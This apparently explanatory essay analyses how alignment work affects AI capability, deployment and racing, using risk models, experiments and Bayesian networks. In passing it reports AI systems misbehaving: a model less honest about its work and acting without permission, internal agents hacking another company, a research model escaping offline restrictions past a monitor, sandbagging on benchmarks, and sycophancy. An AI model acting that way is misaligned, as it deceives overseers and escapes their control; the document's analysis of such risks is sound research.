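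A positive figure means that more capable models look safer. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so by this standard MT-Bench is another capability test. A funder who used it to estimate the fall in M could mistake a rise in C for progress on alignment. The negative figure for sycophancy raises a different concern, because the more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

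These correlations come from comparing different models, so they don't show what happens when a developer applies an alignment technique to one model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) measured this by using a method with adjustable strength on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and testing them with the strength set to 0 and to 2.0.

| Test | Llama at 0 | Llama at 2.0 | Qwen at 0 | Qwen at 2.0 |
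|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| CMMLU (the same in Chinese) | 47.6 | 48.0 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The paper describes the losses as slight, which is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost almost 17 points in mathematics, a fifth of its score. TruthfulQA scores rose for both models while mathematics scores fell, even though Ren and colleagues had found that TruthfulQA correlates closely with capability across models. A technique can therefore break a correlation that holds among existing models, so the correlation is not a reliable way to predict the technique's effects.

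### Is the tax unavoidable?

Researchers now usually define the alignment tax by subtraction. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), it is the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards:

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

A negative alignment tax is then a capability gain, so one calculation covers both the capability loss that concerns developers and the externality that concerned Hendrycks and Mazeika.

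*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the loss part of its definition, which says that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. It cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its abilities more. Results from two datasets are weak evidence that the loss is inevitable. Ouyang and colleagues had already removed most of the loss by changing the training method, and Llama's general-knowledge scores rose slightly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

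Refusals may also account for part of the apparent loss. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares 26 models on questions about cultural knowledge at several levels of sensitivity. Alignment training made models refuse more of the sensitive questions, but accuracy on the questions they answered was higher, averaging about 0.66 for instruction-tuned models and 0.48 for base models. Some of that rise could come from selection, if models refuse the questions they would have got wrong. Model size did not predict the alignment tax among the 17 aligned models with known parameter counts.

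This distinction affects C. If a model still has an ability but declines to use it, an attacker who defeats the refusal can use that ability, and a misaligned system might use it too. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some safety training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning. The evidence fits this hypothesis in selected models but does not show that it holds for all safety training.

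The technique in the five-event model would look better if it carried a real tax, meaning a loss of capability. If it halves M, lowers C from 0.30 to 0.27 and changes nothing else, total risk falls to 0.0289, compared with 0.0321 if C stays at 0.30. But according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to use safety techniques that are easy to add and reduce capability only slightly. The paper gives as an example its own method, which adds synthetic data to the pretraining data and appears to have a marginal effect on general capabilities. If so, the techniques in use are a biased sample, and a typical one will have a capability effect near zero or above it, even if most of the techniques that researchers invent carry a tax.

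None of these figures can be entered directly into the model, because a 17-point fall in school mathematics in a small AI model does not correspond to any particular change in C. The measurements show that some techniques raise capability and others lower it, so an analyst should let C move either way unless she has test results for the technique she is judging.

### Deployment: a release that failed its alignment tests

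Evidence on whether alignment work changes deployment comes mostly from what companies do. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

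In this case, an improvement in measured alignment would have led to more deployment. A technique that fixed both faults would probably have led to the public release of a more capable model in October, so in the five-event model a fall in M would have come with a rise in D.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement in which Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The persistence that makes an agent useful may also lead it to exceed the limits its user set. If so, training it to stop and ask could make it somewhat less capable.

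The case shows that the link exists but not how strong it is. Release decisions depend on a threshold, so a modest improvement in alignment changes nothing if a model is far below the company's bar, but can take it from no release to a full one if it is just below. To estimate an average effect, an analyst would need test scores and release decisions for many models, including those that passed comfortably.

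Worse behaviour on one test does not always stop a company from releasing a model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Anyone who represents such a release gate as a node in a model has to decide which tests count and how strictly the company applies them.

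Cancelling a public release also does not stop internal use of the model. Earlier in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, while working on a cybersecurity test. Mint points out that many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. An analyst who sets D to zero for an unreleased model would miss the risk from its internal use.

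Evidence of misalignment can also hold back training. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. Alignment work that supplies those precautions lets training resume and so raises C, an effect that no benchmark comparison would detect. The incident shows the direction of that effect for only one company in one month.

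### What if only the test scores improve?

Alignment work's effect on deployment depends on how safe a system appears, while its direct benefit depends on how safe the system is. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and brings deployment forward. They answered that in 2022 many companies had no credible safety effort, but that researchers should guard against false confidence in the future.

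Suppose that in the five-event model, a technique teaches the leader's system to pass alignment tests without making it any better aligned. M stays at 0.20, but the leader's managers raise D to 0.80 because the test results look good. With C, R and N unchanged, total risk rises 37 percent, from 0.0462 to 0.0631. This is higher than the risk with all the original side effects (0.0586), because in that case halving M partly offset them.

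Once a system is released, its users decide how much work to give it and how closely to check the results. They may well become less careful as they come to trust it, and the harm a misaligned system could do would then grow without any further decision by the developer. We can't tell from the decision to release a system how much less careful its users will become.

### Racing: what volunteers did in a laboratory

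For alignment work to affect racing, it first has to improve the leader's position, and the rival then has to respond by cutting corners. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the rival's response in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using pairs of volunteers recruited online.

Each volunteer played a company in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, with 2.4 units rather than 1 against a safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

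Playing unsafe risked a setback that could wipe out a player's earnings, but only if that player won the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward a little unsafe play. In a nine-round race, the expected length, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays unsafe once, she wins outright, and her chance of a setback is only 10 percent even at the highest maximum risk, so she can expect about 99 units. The pay-offs therefore partly explain the high level of unsafe play in the results.

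| Maximum setback risk | Players analysed | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that a separate test of each player's willingness to take risks would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose unsafe development more often. But 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits.

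The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their planned tests failed. The clearest pattern in that analysis is that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of playing unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, each extra step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the p-value was 0.113. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that choices in each round depend on everything that happened earlier, so the coefficients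 do not isolate cause and effect.

The better-supported result, that a rival copies a leader's recklessness, is the less relevant one for the five-event model. In the model's example, the leader has made its system safer, and the rival hurries because it has fallen behind. The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from racing. It modestly supports the sign of the second half of the link, but does not give an effect size that would carry over from a £2 prize to a company's release schedule. Game theorists calculate effect sizes by working out a rival's best response from assumed pay-offs, which is a different kind of evidence.

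### Racing: what companies say and do

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that its willingness to pause development depends on its lead over rivals. A company with a narrow lead fears that pausing to fix a problem will only put a rival in front, a risk that shrinks as the lead grows.

This complicates the case for sharing alignment techniques. In the five-event model, publishing the leader's method helped because it lowered N, the chance that the rival's system is misaligned. If the method also makes the rival's product more competitive, publishing it shortens the leader's lead and leaves the leader less room to pause. Keeping such a method private would preserve more of the lead but leave N higher than if it were published. The policy change shows that one company considers its lead relevant to safety decisions, but it doesn't show whether the company follows the written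 rule in practice, and it gives no estimate of how the probability of a pause changes with the lead.

Visible failures may slow a race too. Mint reports that after the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic called on the industry to slow development of its most advanced models and said they would moderate their own pace. Others rejected a slowdown, according to CBS News, arguing that the dangers are overstated or that restraint would let China overtake the United States. If alarm about misalignment slows companies down, alignment work that calms it could speed them up again.

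### The argument that safety makes the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, take the worry about side effects to its limit. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is only four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures resemble the chalk, and they set out four premises:

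1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher than without them.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you should not do it.

It follows that we should not provide safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to reject a premise. They exempt ordinary precautions, since sterilising a surgical instrument does not make it more dangerous later.

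They sort the replies into three families. Optimists reject the first premise and think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that a failure will come but hope to limit the damage. Holists accept that safety makes the first failure worse but deny that this determines what is best overall. They argue that people may learn from a failure, that the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm, or that a catastrophe may be coming anyway, in which case we should still prevent the smaller disasters before it.

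Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimists that safety faces three obstacles. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Second, near-perfect safety requires fine control, which causing damage does not. Third, even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, chance fluctuations will sometimes put danger ahead, with worse results the later this happens. They think the same obstacles limit mitigation, although they concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate harm, just as handles on a rock face make a climber less likely to fall and give a falling climber something to grab.

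They reply to those who hope to learn from failure that if safety makes one climb end worse, it makes every climb end worse. This seems too quick, because the hope is that one fall will change how people approach the next climb. Their reply to those who think catastrophe is coming anyway is more interesting for the link to racing. If AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, which may bring the catastrophe forward.

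Much depends on the certainty in the first premise. If the damage from a failure doubles every year, from 4 units in year two to 16 in year four, then a safety measure that delays a certain failure from year two to year four quadruples the damage. If the measure also has a probability q of preventing failure altogether, expected damage is 16 × (1 − q), which is less than 4 only if q is above 0.75. This is the break-even rule for a single pathway, with severity as one of the factors.

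The three obstacles are good reason to think that no one can reduce the chance of failure to zero, but they don't make failure certain within a given period. A constant yearly chance of failure adds up to near certainty over an unlimited future, but over ten or twenty years a safety measure can change the probability a great deal. The harm may also have a ceiling. The philosophers allow in a footnote that, if it does, their argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. In a model whose top event is already a catastrophe, delaying the fall beyond that height does not make the outcome worse.

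The third premise is the one that bears on the links, and recent events give it some support. OpenAI held back its more capable model because it failed alignment tests, so better alignment would have put a more powerful system into public use. This is only one case, and the argument includes no estimate of how much extra power a given safety measure allows.

### The links and what supports them

The ranges in this table apply to the quantity that each study measured. None of them is an estimate of C, D or R.

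| Link | Sign | Evidence | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training to general test scores | Varies with the technique | Before-and-after tests on two small models in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* | From a loss of 17 points to a gain of 0.5 |
| Instruction training to appeal to users | Positive | Contractors' choices in Ouyang and colleagues | Preferred 71 to 85 percent of the time at equal size |
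| Alignment work to C | Unclear | Indirect: test scores, refusals and OpenAI's halt to training | Unknown |
| Better alignment results to D | Positive near the release threshold | The GPT-6.1 Astra decision | Unknown |
| Users' trust to the autonomy they grant | Probably positive | Reasoning only | Unknown |
| A rival's unsafe move to one's own | Positive | Exploratory results in Fernández Domingos and Han | Odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the game |
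| Falling behind to unsafe development | Positive after two safe moves, otherwise unclear | The same experiment | Odds about a third higher per step, on weak evidence |
| A company's lead to its willingness to pause | Positive | Anthropic's policy change | Unknown |
| Alignment work to R | Probably positive, but sharing a method could reverse it | Reasoning from the links above | Unknown |
| Safety measures to AI's power at first failure | Positive if the third premise holds | The argument of Cappelen and colleagues and one cancelled release | Unknown |

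## How can one shared driver move several basic events?

In the worked example, the technique lowered M and raised D, C and R, and the analyst entered each change by hand. These four changes may have one cause. Suppose the technique makes the leader's system more *steerable*, meaning that it does what people ask more reliably. A more steerable system is less likely to pursue aims of its own, so M falls. It is also easier to sell, which raises D, and people can get harder work out of it, which raises C. The rival notices and hurries, so R rises too. Steerability is a *shared driver*, a variable that changes the probabilities of several basic events. The analyst can replace her four edits with one variable, L, and make each probability depend on it.

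### From four edits to one variable

If she simply added a multiple of L to each probability, a large enough L would push some of them above 1 or below 0. Statisticians avoid this by using the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bL

Here a sets the event's probability when L is 0, and each extra unit of L multiplies the event's odds by e to the power b. L is 0 for the leader's present system and 1 once the leader has fully applied the technique. Each event's invented probabilities before and after the technique then determine its a and b.

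| Event | p at L = 0 | p at L = 1 | a | b | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.81 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | +1.39 | 4.00 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.85 | +0.27 | 1.31 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.30 | −1.39 | +0.54 | 1.71 |

N stays at 0.30 regardless of L. Total risk is 0.0462 at L = 0 and 0.0586 at L = 1, as before. For a technique that is half as effective, the analyst sets L to 0.5 and gets 0.0534 without choosing any new probabilities.

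The driver's own importance follows from the chain rule of calculus. A small rise in L changes each event's probability a little, and each of those changes affects total risk in proportion to the event's Birnbaum importance, B, which is the change in total risk per unit change in that probability:

dF/dL = B₁ × dp₁/dL + B₂ × dp₂/dL + … + Bₙ × dpₙ/dL

With the logit form, an event's response dp/dL equals b × p × (1 − p). The response is largest when p is near 0.50, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near the middle further than one near 0 or 1.

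| Event | Birnbaum importance | Response to L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.141 | −0.130 | −0.0183 |
| D | 0.056 | +0.347 | +0.0195 |
| C | 0.154 | +0.057 | +0.0088 |
| R | 0.081 | +0.086 | +0.0070 |
| Driver | | | +0.0170 |

M has the higher Birnbaum importance, but D responds so much more strongly to steerability that the change in deployment alone cancels the alignment benefit. The driver's importance is positive, so in this model a small increase in steerability raises risk.

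The driver's importance falls from 0.0170 at L = 0 to 0.0096 at L = 1, mainly because deployment has less room left to grow. It also depends on the curve assumed for each probability. Straight lines between the same endpoints would give an importance of 0.0202 at L = 0, and nobody has data that would favour one shape over the other.

### What the driver saves and what it costs

To describe directly how these four events move together, an analyst needs at least six pairwise correlations, and that number grows much faster than the number of events. With a shared driver, the analyst needs only one response per event. Comparing techniques also takes fewer estimates. For ten techniques that all work through steerability, the analyst estimates how far each one moves L, which takes ten numbers instead of forty new probabilities.

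In exchange, the analyst has to define L and say how to recognise a change in it. She also has to assume that the events are independent once L is known, so that nothing else links deployment to racing, for example. The most demanding assumption is that every technique that moves L moves all four events in the same proportions. A technique that only teaches a system to pass alignment tests breaks this assumption because it raises D without changing M. If she modelled it through L, she would wrongly credit it with reducing misalignment. She would need a second driver, such as apparent safety, that acts only on D and R.

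A single driver therefore suits a family of similar techniques, but the analyst needs several for a mixed portfolio, which removes much of the benefit of sharing one.

### How engineers model shared causes

Reactor engineers had to model shared causes because they relied on redundancy. A second pump makes a plant much safer only if the two pumps don't fail together. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that a flood or an earthquake strikes every component at the same time, so an analyst who assumes that components fail independently can greatly understate the chance of failure. She also gives the example of a coup, which affects several parties competing for power at once, but each in a different way. Steerability also has different effects on different events, making M less likely and the others more likely.

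The simplest engineering treatment is the *beta factor*. If each of two pumps fails with probability q, the analyst assumes that a fraction β of q comes from causes that disable both:

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If each pump fails with probability q = 0.01 and a shared cause accounts for a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures, both pumps fail with probability 0.00108. If the failures were independent, that probability would be 0.0001, so the shared cause makes losing both pumps about eleven times as likely.

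The shared cause can also be how an organisation works. In 1994, Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis proposed a method for nuclear plants that traces failures to shared work processes, such as the planning and checking of maintenance. Suppose a minimal cut set, a group of events that together cause the accident, contains two maintenance errors, each with probability 0.01. If a crew that has made one error has a 10 percent chance of making the other, because it followed the same poor procedure both times, the cut set has probability 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. That is ten times the 0.0001 it would have if the errors were independent.

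Murphy and Paté-Cornell put people's decisions between management and the machinery in their SAM framework of 1996 (the letters stand for system, action and management):

P(failure, given the management) = sum over actions of P(failure, given the action) × P(action, given the management)

Suppose a part fails 5 percent of the time if a technician skips a check and 1 percent of the time otherwise. If technicians skip the check one time in ten, the part fails 1.4 percent of the time. If a tight deadline makes them skip it three times in ten, the part fails 2.2 percent of the time. The same deadline applies to every team, so it raises the failure probability of many parts at once. A deadline at an AI company could raise both M, through hurried training and testing, and D, through early release.

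Events can also share an uncertainty without sharing a physical cause, as Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out in 1981. Suppose two valves of the same make fail independently, each with probability p, but the analyst doesn't know p. She thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, which gives a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If p is 0, the valves never fail together, and if p is 0.2, they do so with probability 0.04. The average is 0.02, whereas squaring the mean gives only 0.01. In general, the average of p² equals the squared mean plus the variance, here 0.01 + 0.01. With three such valves, the probability that all fail is 0.004 instead of 0.001. In each simulation trial, the analyst has to draw p once and use it for every valve, because a separate draw for each valve gives the wrong answer.

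In all these cases the shared influence pushes events in the same cut set the same way, which raises the total. In the five-event model, a shared influence can lower it. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether the technique has worked, and L is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Total risk is then the average of 0.0462 and 0.0586, or 0.0524. If she instead averages each probability first and treats the events as independent, she gets 0.0545. This is too high because it includes worlds in which the leader deploys widely because the technique worked, yet still has the old level of misalignment.

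A link between M and N also lowers total risk, because the two events lie on alternative routes to catastrophe and the link makes both routes more likely to be open at the same time. If the rival's system were misaligned whenever the leader's was, total risk would fall from 0.0462 to 0.0420. The model counts a double failure as one catastrophe, so the lower total may not mean less harm if two misaligned systems would do more harm than one. An analyst therefore can't assume that ignoring dependence always errs in the same direction.

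### A cause is more than a correlation

Modellers who know that events move together but not why can use a *copula*, which links variables mathematically without changing their individual distributions. In a common version, they draw a number for each event from a bell curve, with the draws correlated, and an event happens if its number falls below a cutoff. The cutoffs set each event's probability, and the correlation affects how often the events coincide. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes copulas as an option when modellers cannot identify the causal relationship. If they can identify it, they can give the events a common parent in a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, without loops, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

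A copula and a common parent can produce identical correlations, but only the common parent can be used to work out the effect of an intervention. Suppose an analyst thinks L is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives M a probability of 0.15. If she then learns that the leader has not deployed widely, the probability of M rises to 0.171, because the leader's decision is evidence that the technique did not work. If a regulator forbids wide deployment instead, the probability stays at 0.15, because the ban is not evidence about the technique. A copula fitted to M and D reproduces the 0.171 but can't be used to derive the 0.15 under a ban. In a causal network, the analyst derives it by deleting the arrow from L to D, setting D to false and leaving the rest unchanged.

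A funder wants to know what would happen if someone intervened by paying for the technique. The evidence is often only a correlation, such as the finding that more capable chat models score higher on a particular safety test. Putting that correlation in a Bayesian network doesn't show that it is causal, because the network's arrows can be read as causal only if the modeller has good reason to think they are.

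### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built some of the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk. The models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cover nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Some come in pairs, such as ransomware attacks on small and on large companies. Each model estimates expected yearly damage in dollars by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

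The work has six steps.

1. The team chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and kept those that were realistic, historically common and likely to benefit from AI.
2. They broke each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every included stage does.
3. They estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, from incident data and case studies, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model.
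4. They chose two benchmarks as indicators of AI ability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. They combined the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws a value for every factor at random from the experts' ranges, computes the damage, and repeats this many times.

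The fifth step takes the most labour. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the small-company ransomware model, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each of these fifty estimates needed a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a stated confidence in that range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. The other eight models use estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to play five different cybersecurity specialists.

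The artificial experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes as much as 70 percent lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the artificial experts' estimate.

Seven of the nine risk models showed more risk with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The other two, for espionage and large-company ransomware, showed less, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the estimators. The language model's estimates assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact figures for decisions.

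The team used Shapley values to divide the increases among the factors. This method averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. They worked with the logarithm of risk, which turns a product into a sum, so each factor's share depends on the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew. None of the four factors dominated across the nine models, and attempts per attacker were never the largest source of change.

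The same calculation works for the leader's pathway in the five-event model, which is also a product. Halving M accounts for −51.5 percent of the movement, D's rise for +34.9 percent and C's for +13.6 percent, so the changes nearly cancel. The calculation would not apply as directly to total risk, because the rival adds a second route to catastrophe and the two routes do not simply multiply.

### Where the cyber models have a shared driver, and where they don't

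SaferAI's factors are partly dependent. The benchmark score is a parent of many of them, so better AI raises both the number of attackers and their chance of success. The simulation also takes all the factors in a given run from one expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together. If one expert gives two stages a 10 percent chance each and another gives them 50 percent each, the average chance of passing both is 13 percent. Mixing the two experts' answers at random would give 9 percent. Using one expert per run makes the same correction as drawing the valves' failure probability only once.

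Once the simulation has fixed the score and the expert, the factors no longer affect one another. Murray and colleagues give the example of the number of attackers, which should rise if attacks succeed more often, although the models include no such link. Suppose AI doubles the success rate and the extra profit draws in 50 percent more attackers. Successful attacks then triple instead of doubling. The experts may have allowed for some of this when they estimated the number of attackers at each level of AI ability, but the model doesn't show how much.

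The models also treat defences as fixed, because the team expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders in the example cut the success rate by a third, the number of successful attacks would return to double the original. The models further assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. A technique that made refusals much harder to defeat would therefore not change the results, although Murray and colleagues say modellers could add the probability of access as another factor.

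Modellers also need to be careful when using the benchmark score as a shared driver, because it measures ability but does not cause it. A developer that trained a model to memorise the Cybench answers would raise the score without helping any attacker. More worryingly, a model might score below its true ability because testers tried too little or because it concealed what it could do. The methodology paper treats this as a common cause that would make every risk model's estimates too low at once, and says its probability would probably matter more than any other parameter if modellers included it. To avoid relying on single benchmarks, SaferAI proposes unobserved variables for underlying ability that draw on several indicators, much as L underlies M, D, C and R.

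### Is it better to ask experts for the answer directly?

In a public exchange with SaferAI's researchers, a critic raised a more basic objection. He argued that treating factors as independent was a smaller problem than leaving out considerations that could each change the answer enormously. If attacks became very profitable, their number might soar. Companies losing too much money would spend more on defence, attackers would run out of easy targets, and governments might step in. Defenders could use the same AI systems to find and repair their own weaknesses. He would rather give experts everything known about a new AI system and ask them to estimate the likely yearly damage, because they could take all this into account.

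The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. When asked for a total, two experts may imagine different attacks, and nobody can then tell whether they disagree about the facts or interpreted the question differently. A single total also doesn't show which stage of an attack contributes most, which defenders need to know. The researchers agreed that copulas could represent some of the missing dependence, but said experts would have to estimate the extra parameters, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. They cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved experts' estimates, but granted that these might not apply to their kind of model.

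The fact that experts agree more easily on narrow questions did not change the critic's mind. He said that if experts agree about every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organiser's choice of model hides that disagreement.

The critic seems right on this last point, especially about alignment techniques. An analyst could have excellent estimates of M, D, C, R and N and still get the sign of the technique's effect wrong if her model had no links between them. But if an expert directly estimates that the technique lowers risk by a tenth, and new evidence then shows that rivals respond twice as strongly as people thought, nobody can update his estimate without asking him again. SaferAI's researchers hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to check the detailed model. A large gap between the two would be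 a good reason to look for a missing link.

### A network of misalignment risk

Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an entry for a Future Fund prize, uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. Earlier estimates, such as Joseph Carlsmith's in 2021, multiplied a single chain of probabilities. Pilditch objected that a chain hides how one proposition can influence several others.

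The network has eleven true-or-false propositions. Five have no parents, and Pilditch gave them the following central values for 2070, some taken from earlier work.

| Proposition | Probability in 2070 | What it directly influences |
|---|---|---|
| A viable AGI design exists | 65% | Misaligned goals, escape from control, power, a successful build |
| Building an AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% | A successful build |
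| The AGI's dangerous features are opaque to its users | 50% | Incentive to build and deploy |
| Users don't understand the system they put it into | 40% | Misaligned goals, escape from control |
| That system is vulnerable to a catastrophic action | 20% | Power |

A catastrophe requires an AGI with misaligned goals, the ability to escape control and enough power. These three factors also influence the incentive to deploy the AGI, which in turn influences whether anyone builds it. To allow for uncertainty, Pilditch ran the network 10,000 times for each year with inputs drawn from a range. The average probability of catastrophe was 1.68 percent by 2070 and 6.53 percent by 2100. If someone has built an AGI, the averages were 5.32 and 11.22 percent.

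Some shared parents matter much more than others. Using the central values, an AGI design has a 6.1 percent chance of having misaligned goals, the ability to escape control and enough power. Multiplying the three separate probabilities as if they were independent gives 2.5 percent, because this counts the 65 percent chance of a viable design three times. Users' ignorance of their own system is also a shared parent, but the probability of each of its two children varies only between 60 and 80 percent. Ignoring that link changes the answer by about 2 percent of its value.

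A network has less of an advantage over a chain of probabilities than Pilditch suggests. A chain is exact if each probability is conditional on all the earlier ones, however many causes the events share. But people may forget those conditions when they estimate the later probabilities. A network makes the conditions visible but needs large probability tables. The final proposition has five parents, so its table has 32 probabilities, although most are zero, and the table for incentive has 16. Pilditch, who disclaims expertise in AI, marks many of the values as placeholders for experts to replace.

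The link from misalignment to deployment is the most revealing part of the network for judging an alignment technique. The probability that users have an incentive to deploy an AGI is 1 percent if they can see that it is misaligned and able to escape control, and 80 percent if they can see that it is aligned, unable to escape control and without catastrophic power. Better alignment therefore leads to more deployment, as in the five-event model. Yet halving the probability of misaligned goals also exactly halves the network's probability of catastrophe, so the extra deployment does not offset any of the benefit.

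This happens because the extra deployment occurs only when the AGI is aligned, and in this network deploying an aligned AGI does no harm. In the five-event model, the leader's managers respond to the technique and its test results without knowing whether their own system is misaligned, so they also deploy more widely when it is. Pilditch's network could represent this by adding the apparent success of alignment work as a parent of both misaligned goals and the incentive to deploy. It would also need a rival developer to represent racing.

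## How does an influence diagram trace one decision through all three?

Pilditch's network gives a probability of catastrophe but doesn't include a decision for a funder or developer to make. An *influence diagram* is a Bayesian network that also includes the choices open to a decision-maker and the outcome she cares about. An analyst can then make "adopt the technique" a node and follow its arrows through capability, deployment and racing to catastrophe.

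Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of the founding paper, describes them as formal enough for a computer to process and simple enough for people without technical training to read.

### What the nodes and arrows mean

An influence diagram has three kinds of node, and *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016) draws each in a different shape. A *decision node* (rectangle) contains the available options. A *chance node* (oval) is an uncertain quantity with a probability table, as in any Bayesian network. A *value node* (rounded rectangle) is what the decision-maker wants to raise or lower.

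An arrow into a chance or value node means that node may depend directly on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means the decision-maker will know the earlier quantity before she chooses. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out direct influence, while a drawn arrow only allows for it.

*Simple influence diagram*, a guide from Lumina, which makes the modelling program Analytica, explains that an arrow from A to B means only that knowing A would change our expectation of B. As in a Bayesian network, the arrow need not represent a cause. Such arrows are enough for a forecast, but to compare decisions, the analyst needs what Shachter and Heckerman call a causal influence diagram, in which a decision can change a variable only along a path of arrows from the decision to that variable.

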